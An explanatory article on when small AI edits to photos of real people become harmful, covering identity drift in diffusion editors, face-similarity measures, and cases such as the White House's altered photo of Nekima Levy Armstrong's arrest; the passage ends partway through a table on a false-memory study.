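# When small edits to real people's photos become harmful identity alteration

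## What counts as a small edit to a photo of a real person?

Photo retouching is the alteration of a photograph after it is taken. Photographers have retouched portraits since the nineteenth century, mostly making modest changes such as removing a blemish or lightening a shadow. AI tools can now make the same kind of change from a typed sentence. They can alter a real person's skin, features, expression or apparent health and leave the rest of the photo looking untouched. Many such edits are harmless, but some harm the person in the picture, either because they lead other people to believe something false about that person (misrepresentation harm) or because the edit itself treats the person with disrespect, whether or not anyone believes it (dignity harm). Harmful edits are often no larger than harmless ones, at least by the most obvious measure of size, so "small" needs a careful definition.

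Demand for photo edits is large and mostly mundane. Taesiri, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks*, collected 83,000 requests that people posted between 2013 and 2025 to a Reddit forum where skilled editors alter photos for strangers. People were the subject of 53.5% of the requests, and the most common request was to delete something. *A Value-Oriented Investigation of Photoshop's Generative Fill* (2024) describes touch-ups such as removing a tattoo as complicated without generative tools, often requiring several tools and a lot of time. An instruction-guided editor is an AI system that takes a photo and a written instruction and returns an edited photo. It removes most of that effort, but also the human retoucher who might have asked what the picture was for.

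### Subject, requester and audience

An edit involves up to three parties. The subject is the real person in the photo, the requester is whoever asks for the edit, and the audience is whoever sees the result. The source image is the photo before the edit.

Suppose a hospital photographer takes a portrait of Marta, a nurse, after a run of night shifts. An editor removes the dark circles under her eyes and changes nothing else.

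If Marta asked for this edit and sends the picture to her mother, it is hard to object. The circles would have faded by the weekend anyway. Suppose instead that the hospital's recruitment office asked for the same edit without telling her, and put the result on a poster about working nights. Marta has lost a say in how she appears, and would-be nurses get a slightly too favorable impression of the job from her face. Or suppose Marta complains that the rota has made her ill, and the hospital's lawyer presents the same retouched portrait as showing how she looked that week. The circles were evidence, so removing them damages her case.

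The subject's consent doesn't settle the matter either. If Marta had deepened the circles under her eyes before filing her complaint, she would have been both the subject and the requester, and the edit would have wronged the audience.

### Three measures of size

The easiest measure to compute is how much the pixel values change. A common version is the root mean squared (RMS) difference, which is the square root of the average squared change across all pixels and colour channels. In a photo of one million pixels with values from 0 to 255, brightening everything by 5 gives an RMS difference of 5. Painting tears on the subject's cheeks might change 400 pixels by 60 each, which gives an RMS difference of 1.2, so by this measure the tears are about a quarter the size of the brightening edit.

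In *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, Meding and Sorge (2024) made two edits to a photo. One added a stylised pistol, and the other slightly changed the brightness around a hand, which a viewer would hardly see. Both edits had the same RMS difference from the original, 1.83. Meding and Sorge concluded that the extent of a change to the data is not a proper measure of its impact.

A second measure is how noticeable the change is. A low-salience edit is one that viewers are unlikely to notice without the source image beside it. Tears added to a face may be the first thing viewers see, but the edit is still low-salience if they can't tell that the tears were added. Salience also varies with the audience. If an edit removes a scar, the person's sister will notice, but a stranger who never knew about the scar won't. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia,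 2026) accounts for this with a preference study in which only the subjects themselves, or people who knew them personally, judged the likenesses.

The third measure is how much the edit changes the picture's meaning by leading viewers to conclusions about the subject or scene that the original photo did not support. No formula exists for this, and the result depends on where the picture appears.

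| Edit to a portrait | Pixels changed | Noticeable as an edit? | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten the whole photo slightly | Nearly all | No | Little |
| Remove power lines behind her | Few | No | Little |
| Add tears | Very few | No | Much: she is now crying |
| Remove a scar from her cheek | Very few | Only to people who know her | Little in a family album, much in an injury claim |
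| Redraw the photo as a cartoon | Nearly all | At once | Little about how she really looks |

The edits that cause trouble are mostly hard to notice but change the photo's meaning a lot, and the number of pixels changed is nearly useless for finding them.

All three measures compare the edit with the source image, which is itself processed. As Meding and Sorge point out, a digital camera interpolates colours its sensor did not record, suppresses noise, corrects for the lens and adjusts for the colour of the light, usually without notifying the photographer. Some phones even combine shots. Google's Best Take feature swaps faces between group photos taken seconds apart, so that everyone smiles with their eyes open. Each smile is real, but Meding and Sorge observe that a mood can change within ten seconds. For example, someone may have stopped smiling because the others were laughing at a joke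 at their expense. The composite then falsely shows that person sharing in the fun. Since "unedited" cannot mean untouched by software, it is more useful to compare an edit with what a viewer would expect an ordinary photo to record.

The cartoon in the table fails that comparison so obviously that it deceives almost nobody. Viewers do not take a cartoon's skin colour as evidence of someone's complexion. The EU's AI Act similarly limits its definition of a deep fake to content that would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Researchers who test image editors also treat stylisation separately. Ren and colleagues put it in a different category from changes to appearance, and Taesiri and colleagues class "cartoonize this image" among the creative requests that may not need realistic precision. A cartoon can still insult its subject, but it rarely passes for a record of her,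 so realistic edits get most of the attention here.

### How an instruction-guided editor works

Diffusion models, which produce pictures by gradually removing random noise, have dominated AI image editing since 2022, according to the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026). Current systems mostly don't find the dark circles in a photo and paint over them, as a human retoucher might. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes one diffusion-based editor, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in unusual detail. An edit works roughly as follows.

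1. A vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text, reads the photo together with the instruction. It turns them into lists of numbers that represent what the picture contains and what should change. A standing prompt directs it to describe the photo's key features, explain how the instruction should alter them, and "generate a new image" that stays consistent with the original "where appropriate".
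2. A second network, a variational autoencoder or VAE, compresses the photo into a smaller grid of numbers (the "latent"), which keeps more of the fine visual detail. Each cell of the grid stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels, and 192 colour values become 16 numbers.
3. The system creates another grid of pure random noise, where the edited picture will go, and places it alongside the grid for the source image. Position codes mark which is "before" and which is "after".
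4. A large network, the diffusion transformer, looks at all of this and turns the noise into a picture over a series of steps.
5. The VAE expands the finished grid back into pixels.

The fourth step relies on what the network learns in training. Developers mix the grid for a desired picture, x₀, with a grid of noise, x₁: x_t = t·x₀ + (1 − t)·x₁. The mixture is all noise at t = 0 and the clean picture at t = 1. The network learns to predict the direction from noise to picture, x₀ − x₁, using the mixture, the value of t and the output of step 1. To make an edit, the system starts at t = 0 and repeatedly moves a little way in the predicted direction. The successor model described in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) takes 40 such steps, or 4 in a faster version. Its grid is coarser, with one cell per 16 by 16 pixels, but each cell holds four times as many numbers. *Instruction-Based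 Video Editing by Repurposing an Image Editing Model* (2026) outlines much the same design for instruction-based editors generally, not just Alibaba's.

The system doesn't copy the old pixels across at any point in this sequence. The network uses the source image as a reference to make a new picture, so Marta's face is rendered afresh even if the instruction was to change the wall behind her. Developers train the network to reproduce what it should leave unchanged. Qwen-Image-2.0, for example, underwent a round of training that rewarded it for keeping unmodified regions consistent with the source. This produces a strong tendency to reproduce those regions but doesn't guarantee that they will stay the same.

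In *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instructed AI image editors to change nothing, ten times in a row. They scored the results for structural similarity, where 1 means identical. Photographs of animals fell to 0.81 with a version of FLUX.2 and to 0.44 with Qwen-Image-2.0. On two editors whose internals they could inspect, they also ran the compression and the transformer separately. Compression mainly disturbed fine detail, by a fairly stable amount, while the transformer caused most of the accumulating drift in overall colour, tone and structure. The test images showed animals, buildings, scenery and illustrations, so the scores are little direct evidence about human faces. But complexion is a matter of colour and tone, so it would probably drift too.

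A single edit can change parts of a photo outside the area it targets. In *ConserveEdit*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen-Image-Edit on 1,053 test edits for which people had outlined the region that should change. Outside that region, the output differed from the source by the equivalent of an RMS difference of about a quarter of the full brightness range. At the editor's preferred, higher resolution, the figure was nearer 8%. These figures probably overstate what a viewer would see, because a sideways shift of a few pixels raises the measured difference across the whole picture. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) reports similar shifts in viewpoint and scale, along with changes in texture and lighting, when Gemini, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 were prompted to replace a red bus with a yellow taxi.

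In older retouching software, a cloning brush changes only the pixels under it, so a retoucher who lightens the skin below Marta's eyes cannot reshape her jaw by accident. AI editors can regain some of that protection with a mask, a map of which pixels may change. The software uses the new picture inside the mask and the source image everywhere else, so the area outside the mask stays exactly the same. Photoshop's Generative Fill falls between the two kinds of tool because it uses AI but works on an area that the user selects.

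According to *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026), a mask with a hard edge can leave a visible seam, and blending the seam away may let changes leak outside the mask again. When Jiang and colleagues had software draw the mask, on 48% of turns the edit still changed a nearby face or piece of text that it should have protected. Adding a separate check on the protected items cut this to 2%, although the whole system then met all its conditions on only 53% of turns. A mask around the face also doesn't help when the requester wants the face itself changed. An editor asked to make Marta smile has to be free to redraw her mouth and cheeks, and it may make them look like someone else's.

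### Requested changes and identity drift

An identity alteration is a change to a trait that people use to recognise someone or place them in a social group, such as facial features, skin tone, apparent race, age or disability. Sometimes the requester wants this change. When the tool introduces it unasked while making another edit, it is called identity drift.

Taesiri and colleagues told GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest image editor, to change the colour of a person's shirt, fed the result back in, and repeated the process. After several rounds, the face differed considerably from the original. They also found that AI editors tended to smooth skin and polish faces when asked only to do something else. Unrequested changes can therefore follow a pattern, in this case towards conventional good looks. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) also found a pattern in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*,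 where most of the edited portraits came out with lighter skin even though the instructions never mentioned skin colour.

The GPT-4o result is from early 2025, and editors have improved a lot since. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), a developer's report on its own editor, tracked face embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from a face that let a program measure how alike two faces are. Faces lost their identity over successive edits with Kontext and two rivals, though more slowly with Kontext. As of September 2026, Ren and colleagues still found identity drift in current systems, including GPT-Image-2, and more of it after repeated edits or when the person was small in the frame. They work for a company that sells a tool for preserving identity, so they have an interest in the problem being serious. But their finding about small faces fits the mechanism, because a face 80 pixels wide spans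 only five cells of Qwen-Image-2.0's grid.

Drift is easy to miss because, as Seo and colleagues remark, the editor still returns a plausible picture, and a requester who wanted a new shirt will look at the shirt. The audience cannot check for drift because they never had the source image.

Requested changes are harder to tell apart from drift than the definitions suggest, because people write vague instructions. "Make this look better" is a typical one in the Reddit data. If the recruitment office asks for Marta to "look more professional" and the edited photo gives her smoother skin and a narrower nose, the office may feel that it got what it asked for, but Marta may well disagree.

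## When does an edit change who the picture shows?

Everyone who works with Marta would recognise her on the recruitment poster, even with smoother skin and a narrower nose. Whether the poster preserves her identity is harder to answer, because "identity" has at least three senses. It can mean recognisability, so that people who know the subject can tell who it is. It can mean group membership, so that viewers place the subject in the same race, age group, religion or other category as before. It can also mean that the picture matches the subject's own sense of who they are. An edit often changes all three, but not always.

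Suppose the editor replaces Marta's short dark hair with long auburn hair. A colleague walking past the poster may not recognise her. But her apparent race, age and health haven't changed, and if she has never cared much about her hair, she will still see herself in the picture.

An edit can change which group a person appears to belong to without changing their face. For example, a man who lost his faith years ago might still wear a small cross out of habit. If an editor erases the cross, strangers no longer have that reason to think he is Christian, but his friends recognise him just as easily and he feels no less himself.

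An edit can disturb the subject's sense of self even if nobody else would notice it. Perhaps Marta has a slight bump on her nose that her late father also had. Smoothing it away wouldn't stop anyone recognising her or change anyone's guess about her background, but she may feel that the woman on the poster isn't quite her. In this third sense, an edited picture can also be more faithful than the original. A trans woman may find that a portrait edited to give her a softer jaw looks more like her than the unedited photo.

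When developers report that an editor "preserves identity", they nearly always mean recognisability, because it is the only one of the three they can easily measure.

### How software measures recognisability

The number comes from comparing face embeddings, which are usually lists of several hundred numbers. In training, a face-recognition network sees many photos of many people, and its developers adjust it until photos of the same person produce similar lists and photos of different people produce dissimilar ones. The usual way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

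cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

To get a yes or no answer, developers choose a threshold and count any pair that scores above it as the same person. The right threshold depends on the use. A passport gate should let through very few impostors, so it needs a stricter threshold than a phone that sorts holiday photos. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026), which tests AI previews of cosmetic surgery, uses 0.6 as a rough reference, with the caution that thresholds vary with the software, the image preparation and the acceptable rate of false matches. Ren and colleagues report both the similarity and an "identity match rate", based on whether each output is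 similar enough to the subject to count as a match.

The toy example below shows what can go wrong, using invented embeddings of only three numbers each. Suppose Marta has brown skin. One edit makes it several shades lighter, and another gives her different eyes, eyebrows and lips but keeps her skin tone the same.

| Picture | Invented embedding | Similarity to source | Result at a threshold of 0.6 |
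|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | (6, 3, 2) | 1.00 | Match |
| Much lighter skin | (6, −2, 3) | 0.73 | Match |
| Different eyes, eyebrows and lips | (3, −2, 6) | 0.49 | No match |

Each list has a length of 7, since 6² + 3² + 2² = 49. For the lighter skin, the top of the fraction is 6×6 + 3×(−2) + 2×3 = 36, and 36/49 is about 0.73. The edit would therefore pass an automatic test of whether it preserved Marta's identity, even if everyone who saw the poster now took her for a white woman.

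### What people rely on to recognise a face

Whether a real network would rank the two edits this way depends on which features it relies on. Abudarham and Yovel (2016) studied the same question in people. In *Reverse engineering the face space*, they looked for features that make a face look like someone else's when they change. They asked students to rate photos of 100 white men, all with neutral expressions and without glasses or beards, on 20 facial features. Agreement varied by feature, with a typical correlation between two raters of 0.80 for lip thickness but only 0.34 for mouth size. Abudarham and Yovel reasoned that a feature helps people tell faces apart only if they can judge it reliably, so the features with high agreement should matter most.

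To test this, they took 15 of the men and used Photoshop to replace five features of each face with features from other men in the set. One version had new lip thickness, hair colour, eye colour, eye shape and eyebrow thickness, all features with high agreement. Another had a new mouth size, eye distance, face proportion, nose size and skin colour, all with lower agreement. Forty-eight online participants compared the altered faces with a second, unaltered photo of the same man. They rated each pair from 1 (definitely the same person) to 6 (definitely different people). They also rated pairs of genuine photos, which allowed Abudarham and Yovel to put the results on a common scale:

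perceived change = (altered pair − same-person pair) / (different-people pairs − same-person pair)

A score of 0 means the altered face passed for the same man as easily as a genuine photo did, and 1 means it looked like a stranger. The faces with new lips, hair, eyes and eyebrows averaged 1.03, while those with new mouths, noses, proportions and skin colour averaged 0.47.

A further version of the experiment suggests that which features change matters more than how much the face changes overall. It again replaced the lips, hair, eyes and eyebrows, but with features from randomly chosen men instead of the most contrasting ones. Based on ratings of all 20 features, these faces differed less from the originals than the faces with new noses and skin colour did (16.3 against 20.8). Yet participants perceived about twice as much change in them (0.92).

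Abudarham and Yovel call the first set of features critical for identity and the second set non-critical. The second set's score of 0.47 is almost halfway to a stranger, so "non-critical" slightly understates its effect. The experiment also doesn't isolate skin colour, which changed together with four other features. And since every donor was a white man, it didn't test anything like the change in the toy example. Abudarham and Yovel suggest that people give skin colour little weight because it looks different in different lighting. They didn't test lighting, but they tested a similar idea for head angle and found that features such as face proportion and nose shape become harder to compare when the head turns. They also caution that the critical features may differ for other groups. Hair colour, for example, is less useful where nearly everyone's hair is dark.

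Later work from Yovel's laboratory supports the distinction. Abudarham, Bate and colleagues (2021), in *Developmental prosopagnosics and super recognizers rely on the same facial features*, showed altered photos of ten male celebrities to 33 people with exceptional face recognition and 36 ordinary viewers. Hardly anyone in either group could identify the celebrities when four or five critical features had changed. Changing non-critical features reduced recognition much less. The exceptional recognisers still did well with all five changed, but ordinary viewers did worse once four had changed. The fourth was skin colour, but because the features always changed in the same order, the drop could be due to skin colour or to the number of changes. In a separate matching task, people with lifelong difficulty in recognising faces also saw more difference when critical features changed than when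 non-critical ones did.

An earlier study by the same group found that hair affected recognition more than any other critical feature. Marta's auburn hair might therefore make her harder for colleagues to recognize than a new complexion would. Colleagues may also be poor at noticing changes to the traits that place her in a group. *Hey, that's you*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, describes a 2019 study in which Bülthoff and Zhao found that people remember what is peculiar to a familiar face more precisely than categorical information, such as how feminine it is.

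Face-recognition networks are similar to people in this respect. In *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*, Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel (2021) trained a network on 300,000 photos of 1,000 people and then tested it on altered faces of the kind used in the 2016 experiments. In its embeddings, faces with altered critical features were further from the original than faces with altered non-critical features. The gap was smaller in a network trained to recognise objects. When the researchers compared raw pixels instead, they found no significant gap, and two photos of one man with non-critical changes were as far apart as photos of two different men.

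The likely reason is that networks are trained to match photos of the same person in different light and from different angles, and features that vary with light and angle don't help much with that. In *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features, and identity face classification*, Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 64 selections of photos, varying the number of people and the number of photos of each. The networks became sensitive to the critical features only when both numbers were large. The training photos showed only white faces, so again there is little evidence about other people's faces.

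Embeddings still contain information about race. *Social and sexual consequences of facial femininity in a non-human primate*, a study of mandrills that borrowed a human face-recognition network, points out that such embeddings also encode sex and ethnic origin, though they vary relatively little with lighting, pose and expression. A drastic change of complexion could therefore push a real score below the threshold. The invented 0.73 is a plausible score for a skin tone edit, but a developer would have to measure the real score for each network and each edit.

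### Similarity scores in tests of image editors

Similarity scores for real edits vary widely. In *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026), faces edited by an ordinary cloud service had a cosine similarity of 0.389 to the originals, compared with 0.766 for a system that masks the face before sending the photo to the cloud. The ordinary service's score falls below the rough 0.6 threshold for treating two faces as the same person. But as *Localize, Don't Beautify* points out, a high score can simply mean that the editor didn't make the requested change, and when software pastes original pixels back into the result, those pixels raise the score.

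Face editors can score well on preserving identity while still changing features they weren't asked to change. In the largest test of face editing so far, *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) generated about a million images with six editors, applying four instructions in a row to photos of celebrities. They compared each result with other photos of the same celebrity and kept the highest similarity score. They report that most editors preserved more than 70% of a person's facial identity, although this figure refers to a cosine similarity of 0.7, which is not a percentage of identity. The editors also made about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions, such as a new hair colour when the instruction only mentioned hairstyle. They made more of these changes to men, especially dark-skinned men, and to older people.

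Nair and colleagues limited their instructions to hair, hats, glasses and pose. They left out changes to the nose and jaw because these affect identity preservation, and changes to expression and make-up because they are hard to evaluate. Those were sensible choices for a benchmark, but they exclude many of the edits most likely to cause harm. A good result on this benchmark is not evidence that an editor handles a request for a narrower nose well.

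The scores also match human judgment only modestly. *FED-Bench* (2026), a test of edits to facial expressions, compared several automatic identity measures with people's judgments of which results preserved identity. The measures matched those judgments between 54% and 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and face embeddings did best. People also agree only modestly with one another. In *MYSTIQUE* (2026), which tests the transfer of one person's face onto another's performance, agreement between raters was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

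*MYSTIQUE* lists several reasons to distrust cosine similarity as a measure of likeness. Recognition networks learn to give a yes or no answer about whether a face belongs to a given person, which is a different task from grading how strong a likeness is. Developers train them to cope with poor image quality, so they can miss fine detail, and they respond little to the shape of the face. The score is therefore weakest for much of portrait retouching, because smoothing skin mostly removes fine detail and slimming a face changes its shape. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) describes a related mismatch in compressed photos, where a picture can look worse to people but match the original better, or the reverse. *MYSTIQUE* also notes that if developers train an editor to do well on a recognition network and then test it with the same network, the score will favour that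 editor.

### Measuring the amount of retouching

An alternative is to measure how different the person looks, whether or not they remain recognisable. Kee and Farid did this for advertising and magazine photos in *A Perceptual Metric for Photo Retouching* (2011), when several countries were considering mandatory labels for retouched pictures. Their patent, *Perceptual Rating of Digital Image Retouching* (2015), explains the method in full.

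Kee and Farid collected 468 pairs of before-and-after photos, mostly from the websites of retouchers advertising their work. They recruited 390 people online, who each flipped between the two versions of 70 pairs and rated how different the person looked, from 1 (very similar) to 5 (very different). Each pair received 50 ratings. Their software then reduced the differences between the two versions to eight numbers. Four measured changes in shape, using the average and spread of the warping in the face and in the body. The other four measured changes to the surface of the face: how much the retoucher had blurred or sharpened it, and how much its local contrast and structure had changed.

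Kee and Farid trained a statistical model to predict the human ratings from these eight numbers. They trained it on 467 pairs, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every pair. The predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the average human rating, and were off by 0.30 points on average and 1.19 at worst. A model based only on the mean squared difference between pixels (the square of the RMS difference) reached a correlation of just 0.30, so Kee and Farid's measure is far better at predicting how much retouching people see.

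The software overrated the removal of blemishes from a boy's face, which changed a lot of skin but didn't make him look very different to people. It underrated the addition of make-up to a woman and of teeth to a man, small physical changes that made a large difference to how they looked. It would probably underrate a change of skin tone as well. It works on brightness values and discards colour, and it evens out overall differences in brightness before measuring shape. It also leaves brightness out of its measure of local similarity, because brightness had not affected people's ratings of this set of photos. An even lightening of the skin would therefore have little effect on the eight numbers.

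Even a perfect rating would measure how much a photo was retouched, not how much harm the retouching did. Kee and Farid asked people how different the subject looked, not whether the change misled anyone or whether the subject had agreed to it. Removing the dark circles under Marta's eyes gets the same rating whether she sends the picture to her mother or the hospital's lawyer produces it as evidence. The patent proposes a browser that hides any picture rated above a limit the user chooses. It would hide a heavily retouched fashion shot but display the lawyer's picture of Marta. According to Live Science's *'Perfect' Celebrity Photos to Get Reality Check*, the inventors wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the rating could reduce the ill effects of retouched images.

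### Harm to someone who is still recognisable

Sometimes an edit does harm only if the similarity score stays high. The lawyer's retouched portrait damages Marta's case because everyone in the room can see that it is her, and a recognition program would confirm it. If nobody could recognise her, the portrait would prove nothing about her health. Likewise, if the recruitment office lightens her skin, viewers form a false belief about a real nurse whom her patients may know. They would not form that belief about her if the edit made her unrecognisable.

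Low scores are also an unreliable warning, because harmless edits can cause them. If Marta asks to see herself with a different hairstyle and thick-rimmed glasses, the score may drop without harming anyone. The score is most useful for catching identity drift. If the instruction was to repaint the wall behind her, any large drop in facial similarity means the editor changed something it should have left alone. Even then, a high score doesn't rule out drift in her complexion or apparent age.

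A tester has to check each trait separately to find out whether an edit has changed a subject's apparent group. In their audit, Seo and colleagues score changes in skin tone, race, gender and age separately. Nair and colleagues built a table of 35 kinds of feature that shows which unrequested changes accompany which instructions, so a developer can see, for example, how often a request for red hair also produced stubble. A reviewer can use a list of this kind to object to specific changes, but someone still has to show the subject the picture and ask whether she sees herself in it.

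## What can a small edit make other people believe?

Asking Marta whether she sees herself in the picture does nothing for the people who have never met her. They can only go by the photo, and misrepresentation harm works through them. It has four links:

1. The photo looks authentic, so viewers treat it as a record of what a camera saw.
2. A changed detail carries a false claim about the subject.
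3. The audience accepts the claim.
4. The subject bears a cost as a result.

The hospital lawyer's portrait of Marta has all four. It looks like an ordinary staff photo, and the clear skin under her eyes implies that she was well rested that week. The court has no other picture to compare it with, so she may lose her case.

Breaking any link prevents this kind of harm. An obvious cartoon or joke breaks the first, and a clear label should too. An edit that only brightens the wall behind Marta contains no claim about her. Her sister won't believe a false claim about her face, and neither will anyone who has seen the source image. If her mother wrongly believes that Marta has been sleeping well, that does Marta little harm.

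These protections can easily fail, though. A label can disappear when someone takes a screenshot. An edit meant as a joke can mislead people who don't recognise it as one, and a known original helps only those who have seen it. These protections were tested in January 2026, when the White House posted a photo of a real arrest with tears added to the woman's face.

### The arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong

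Nekima Levy Armstrong is a civil rights attorney and a former president of the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. On 18 January 2026, she took part in a protest inside a church in St. Paul, Minnesota, because one of its pastors also worked for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants. Federal agents arrested her four days later, and both her husband and one of the agents filmed the arrest. Her husband's video, described in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026), shows her asking the agent not to record her. He replied that the footage was "not going to be on Twitter" and added, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

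*White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*, an Associated Press fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal, gives the times of the posts on X about Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the arrest at 9:28 a.m. Eastern time. At 10:21, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photo of Levy Armstrong in custody with a neutral expression. At 10:54, the White House posted a version in which she was weeping. The White House had also added text calling her a "far-left agitator" arrested for "orchestrating church riots", according to Lead Stories' *Nekima Levy Armstrong Was Not Visibly Crying When Arrested By FBI* (2026).

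The two pictures show the same moment. The Associated Press pointed out that the badge on the person behind Levy Armstrong hung in the same position in both, and that the same lights shone through the curtain. The digital rights group EFF and Levy Armstrong's lawyers also found that her skin was darker in the White House version. It is less certain which software made the edit, because watermark checks gave inconsistent results.

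According to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*, the altered photo was highly realistic, had no watermark or other sign of editing, and could be recognized as fake only by comparing it with the other version. That makes it a low-salience edit. The added tears falsely suggested that she had broken down when agents arrested her. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, was present and described her as calm and composed. Her husband's video, which is more than seven minutes long, never shows her crying.

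Many viewers eventually learned the truth. SheThePeople's *White House Posts Doctored Photo of Civil Rights Activist's Arrest* reports that Community Notes, which lets X users add context to posts, marked the image as digitally altered. But this correction depended largely on luck. EFF observed that the public might never have known what the arrest looked like if Noem had not already posted the original. Few subjects can count on a husband with a camera, or on one official publishing the original half an hour before another publishes the edit.

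Levy Armstrong was in jail when her husband told her about the picture by phone. International Business Times UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo* quotes her reaction on seeing it after her release: "They darkened my skin, exaggerated my features, and had me looking hysterical." She compared it to racist propaganda from the era of segregation and said it was degrading to be reduced to a "scared crying woman". She believed the government had invented a picture in which she looked weak because arresting her had failed to break her. She also linked the image to the prosecution, telling the news programme Democracy Now! that "they have altered the facts, just as they altered my image" to criminalise peaceful protest.

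Defence lawyers disagreed about how much the picture might harm her case. In The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI*, Jeffrey Lichtman argued that it made her look "weak and scared", which some people might take as a sign of guilt. Ron Kuby thought a defence lawyer should try to prevent a repeat, but that no judge would dismiss the charges or impose a meaningful penalty because of it. He thought the real outrage was that a disorderly conduct case had become a federal prosecution. Both could be right, since a picture can influence a few potential jurors without being serious enough to end a case.

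### The defence that it was a meme

The White House did not claim the picture was genuine. Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director, attacked people who "reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes" and wrote, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." A spokesperson told NOTUS that the White House account often posts memes to communicate its message.

The account had posted plenty of AI-made cartoons, so regular followers had reason to expect exaggeration. This gives some support to the argument that nobody should have taken the picture literally if it was a meme. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant interviewed in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026), thought that people who spend a lot of time online would recognise the meme at once. But he added that their grandparents might not, and would ask their children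 about it because it looked real. Henry meant this as praise, since confusion helps a post to spread, but his remark also implies that the picture would deceive part of the audience.

David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Huamani that the word "meme" seemed to be an attempt to deflect criticism by passing the picture off as a joke, like the earlier cartoons. He found the picture's purpose "much more ambiguous" than theirs. A cartoon of Levy Armstrong sobbing would have mocked her just as harshly, but people might also believe the realistic version. The text on the picture made this more likely, because a viewer who checked whether agents had arrested her would have found that they had.

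Dorr's explanation also came in the afternoon, hours after the post, so it didn't help viewers who had already seen the picture and moved on.

### The picture in court

In early February, Kushner used the picture in Levy Armstrong's defence when he asked the court to lift restrictions on her release, such as having to seek permission to travel. In his motion, quoted in Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake*, he noted that her co-defendants did not face the same conditions and cited the false tears and darkened face as part of the government's "nakedly obvious bad faith".

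EFF had predicted that Levy Armstrong's lawyers could make a more ambitious use of the image, presenting it as a sign that the Justice Department bore a grudge against her and had charged her vindictively. On 31 August, most of the more than 30 defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case as a vindictive and selective prosecution, according to Raw Story's *'Vindictive' DOJ cases in peril* (2026). They mainly argued that President Trump had ordered the charges as political retaliation, which is a much broader complaint than one about a photo. The government filed its opposition on 16 October, according to NACDL's case tracker, *United States v. Levy-Armstrong et al*, which lists no ruling on the motion up to that date. Levy Armstrong has pleaded not guilty. Burris's *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations* describes a further filing from her on 10 November.

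### Georgie Purcell and Zohran Mamdani

The White House left little doubt that someone had meant to change the photo. Intent was less clear in January 2024, when the Australian broadcaster Nine News showed an altered photo of Georgie Purcell, a Victorian state MP, in a report about duck hunting. The edit had enlarged her breasts and turned her dress into a top and skirt that exposed her midriff. Purcell posted the altered photo beside the original. Nine apologised and said that its graphics staff had resized the photo and that "automation by Photoshop" had made it inconsistent with the original. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, replied that the changes would have required human intervention and approval.

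The two statements can both be true. Software may well have added the bare midriff without anyone requesting it, which would be a case of identity drift, and somebody at Nine still put the result on air without comparing it carefully with the source image. Viewers couldn't tell whether the change was deliberate. They saw a politician who appeared to be dressed for a different occasion, and they saw her in a news bulletin, where people expect photos to be accurate. Purcell could correct the record because she knew what she had worn and had the original photo to prove it.

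In June 2025, Zohran Mamdani was running against Andrew Cuomo in the Democratic primary for mayor of New York. A draft mailer from Fix the City, an outside group that supported Cuomo, showed Mamdani with a longer, darker and fuller beard than in the source photo, but with the same clothes and expression. The text accused him of rejecting the police, Israel and Jewish rights. Mamdani, who is Muslim, called the edit Islamophobic. Fix the City said that a vendor had proposed the design, and that the group had rejected it for production and had it corrected. If so, the altered version was never mailed, and most people who saw it did so online because a journalist had drawn attention to it.

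An untrimmed beard does not by itself make a man look bad. The edit becomes damaging only if voters associate a long dark beard with religious extremism, and the accusations beside the photo encouraged them to. On a poster for a barber's shop, the same edit would be odd but not damaging. A reviewer who asks only whether the changed detail is discreditable in itself would therefore approve this edit.

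### Do edited photos change what people remember?

None of these cases reveals how many people formed a false belief. Experiments can measure that, and the closest one to AI retouching comes from Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*. They recruited 200 people in the United States and gave them two minutes to look through 24 photos, including news pictures, holiday snaps and a wedding. The participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes before looking at a second set of pictures, which differed between four groups of 50:

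- One group saw the same photos again.
- One saw photos in which Photoshop's AI had altered 12 of the 24, for example by changing a woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity or the time of day.
- One saw five-second AI videos made from the original photos.
- One saw AI videos made from the altered photos.

Finally, everyone answered a question about each original photo, such as whether the bride had been smiling. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure. The researchers counted each wrong answer as a false memory.

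| Second set of pictures | False memories, out of 12 | Correct memories, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| Videos of original photos | 2.8 | 7.0 |
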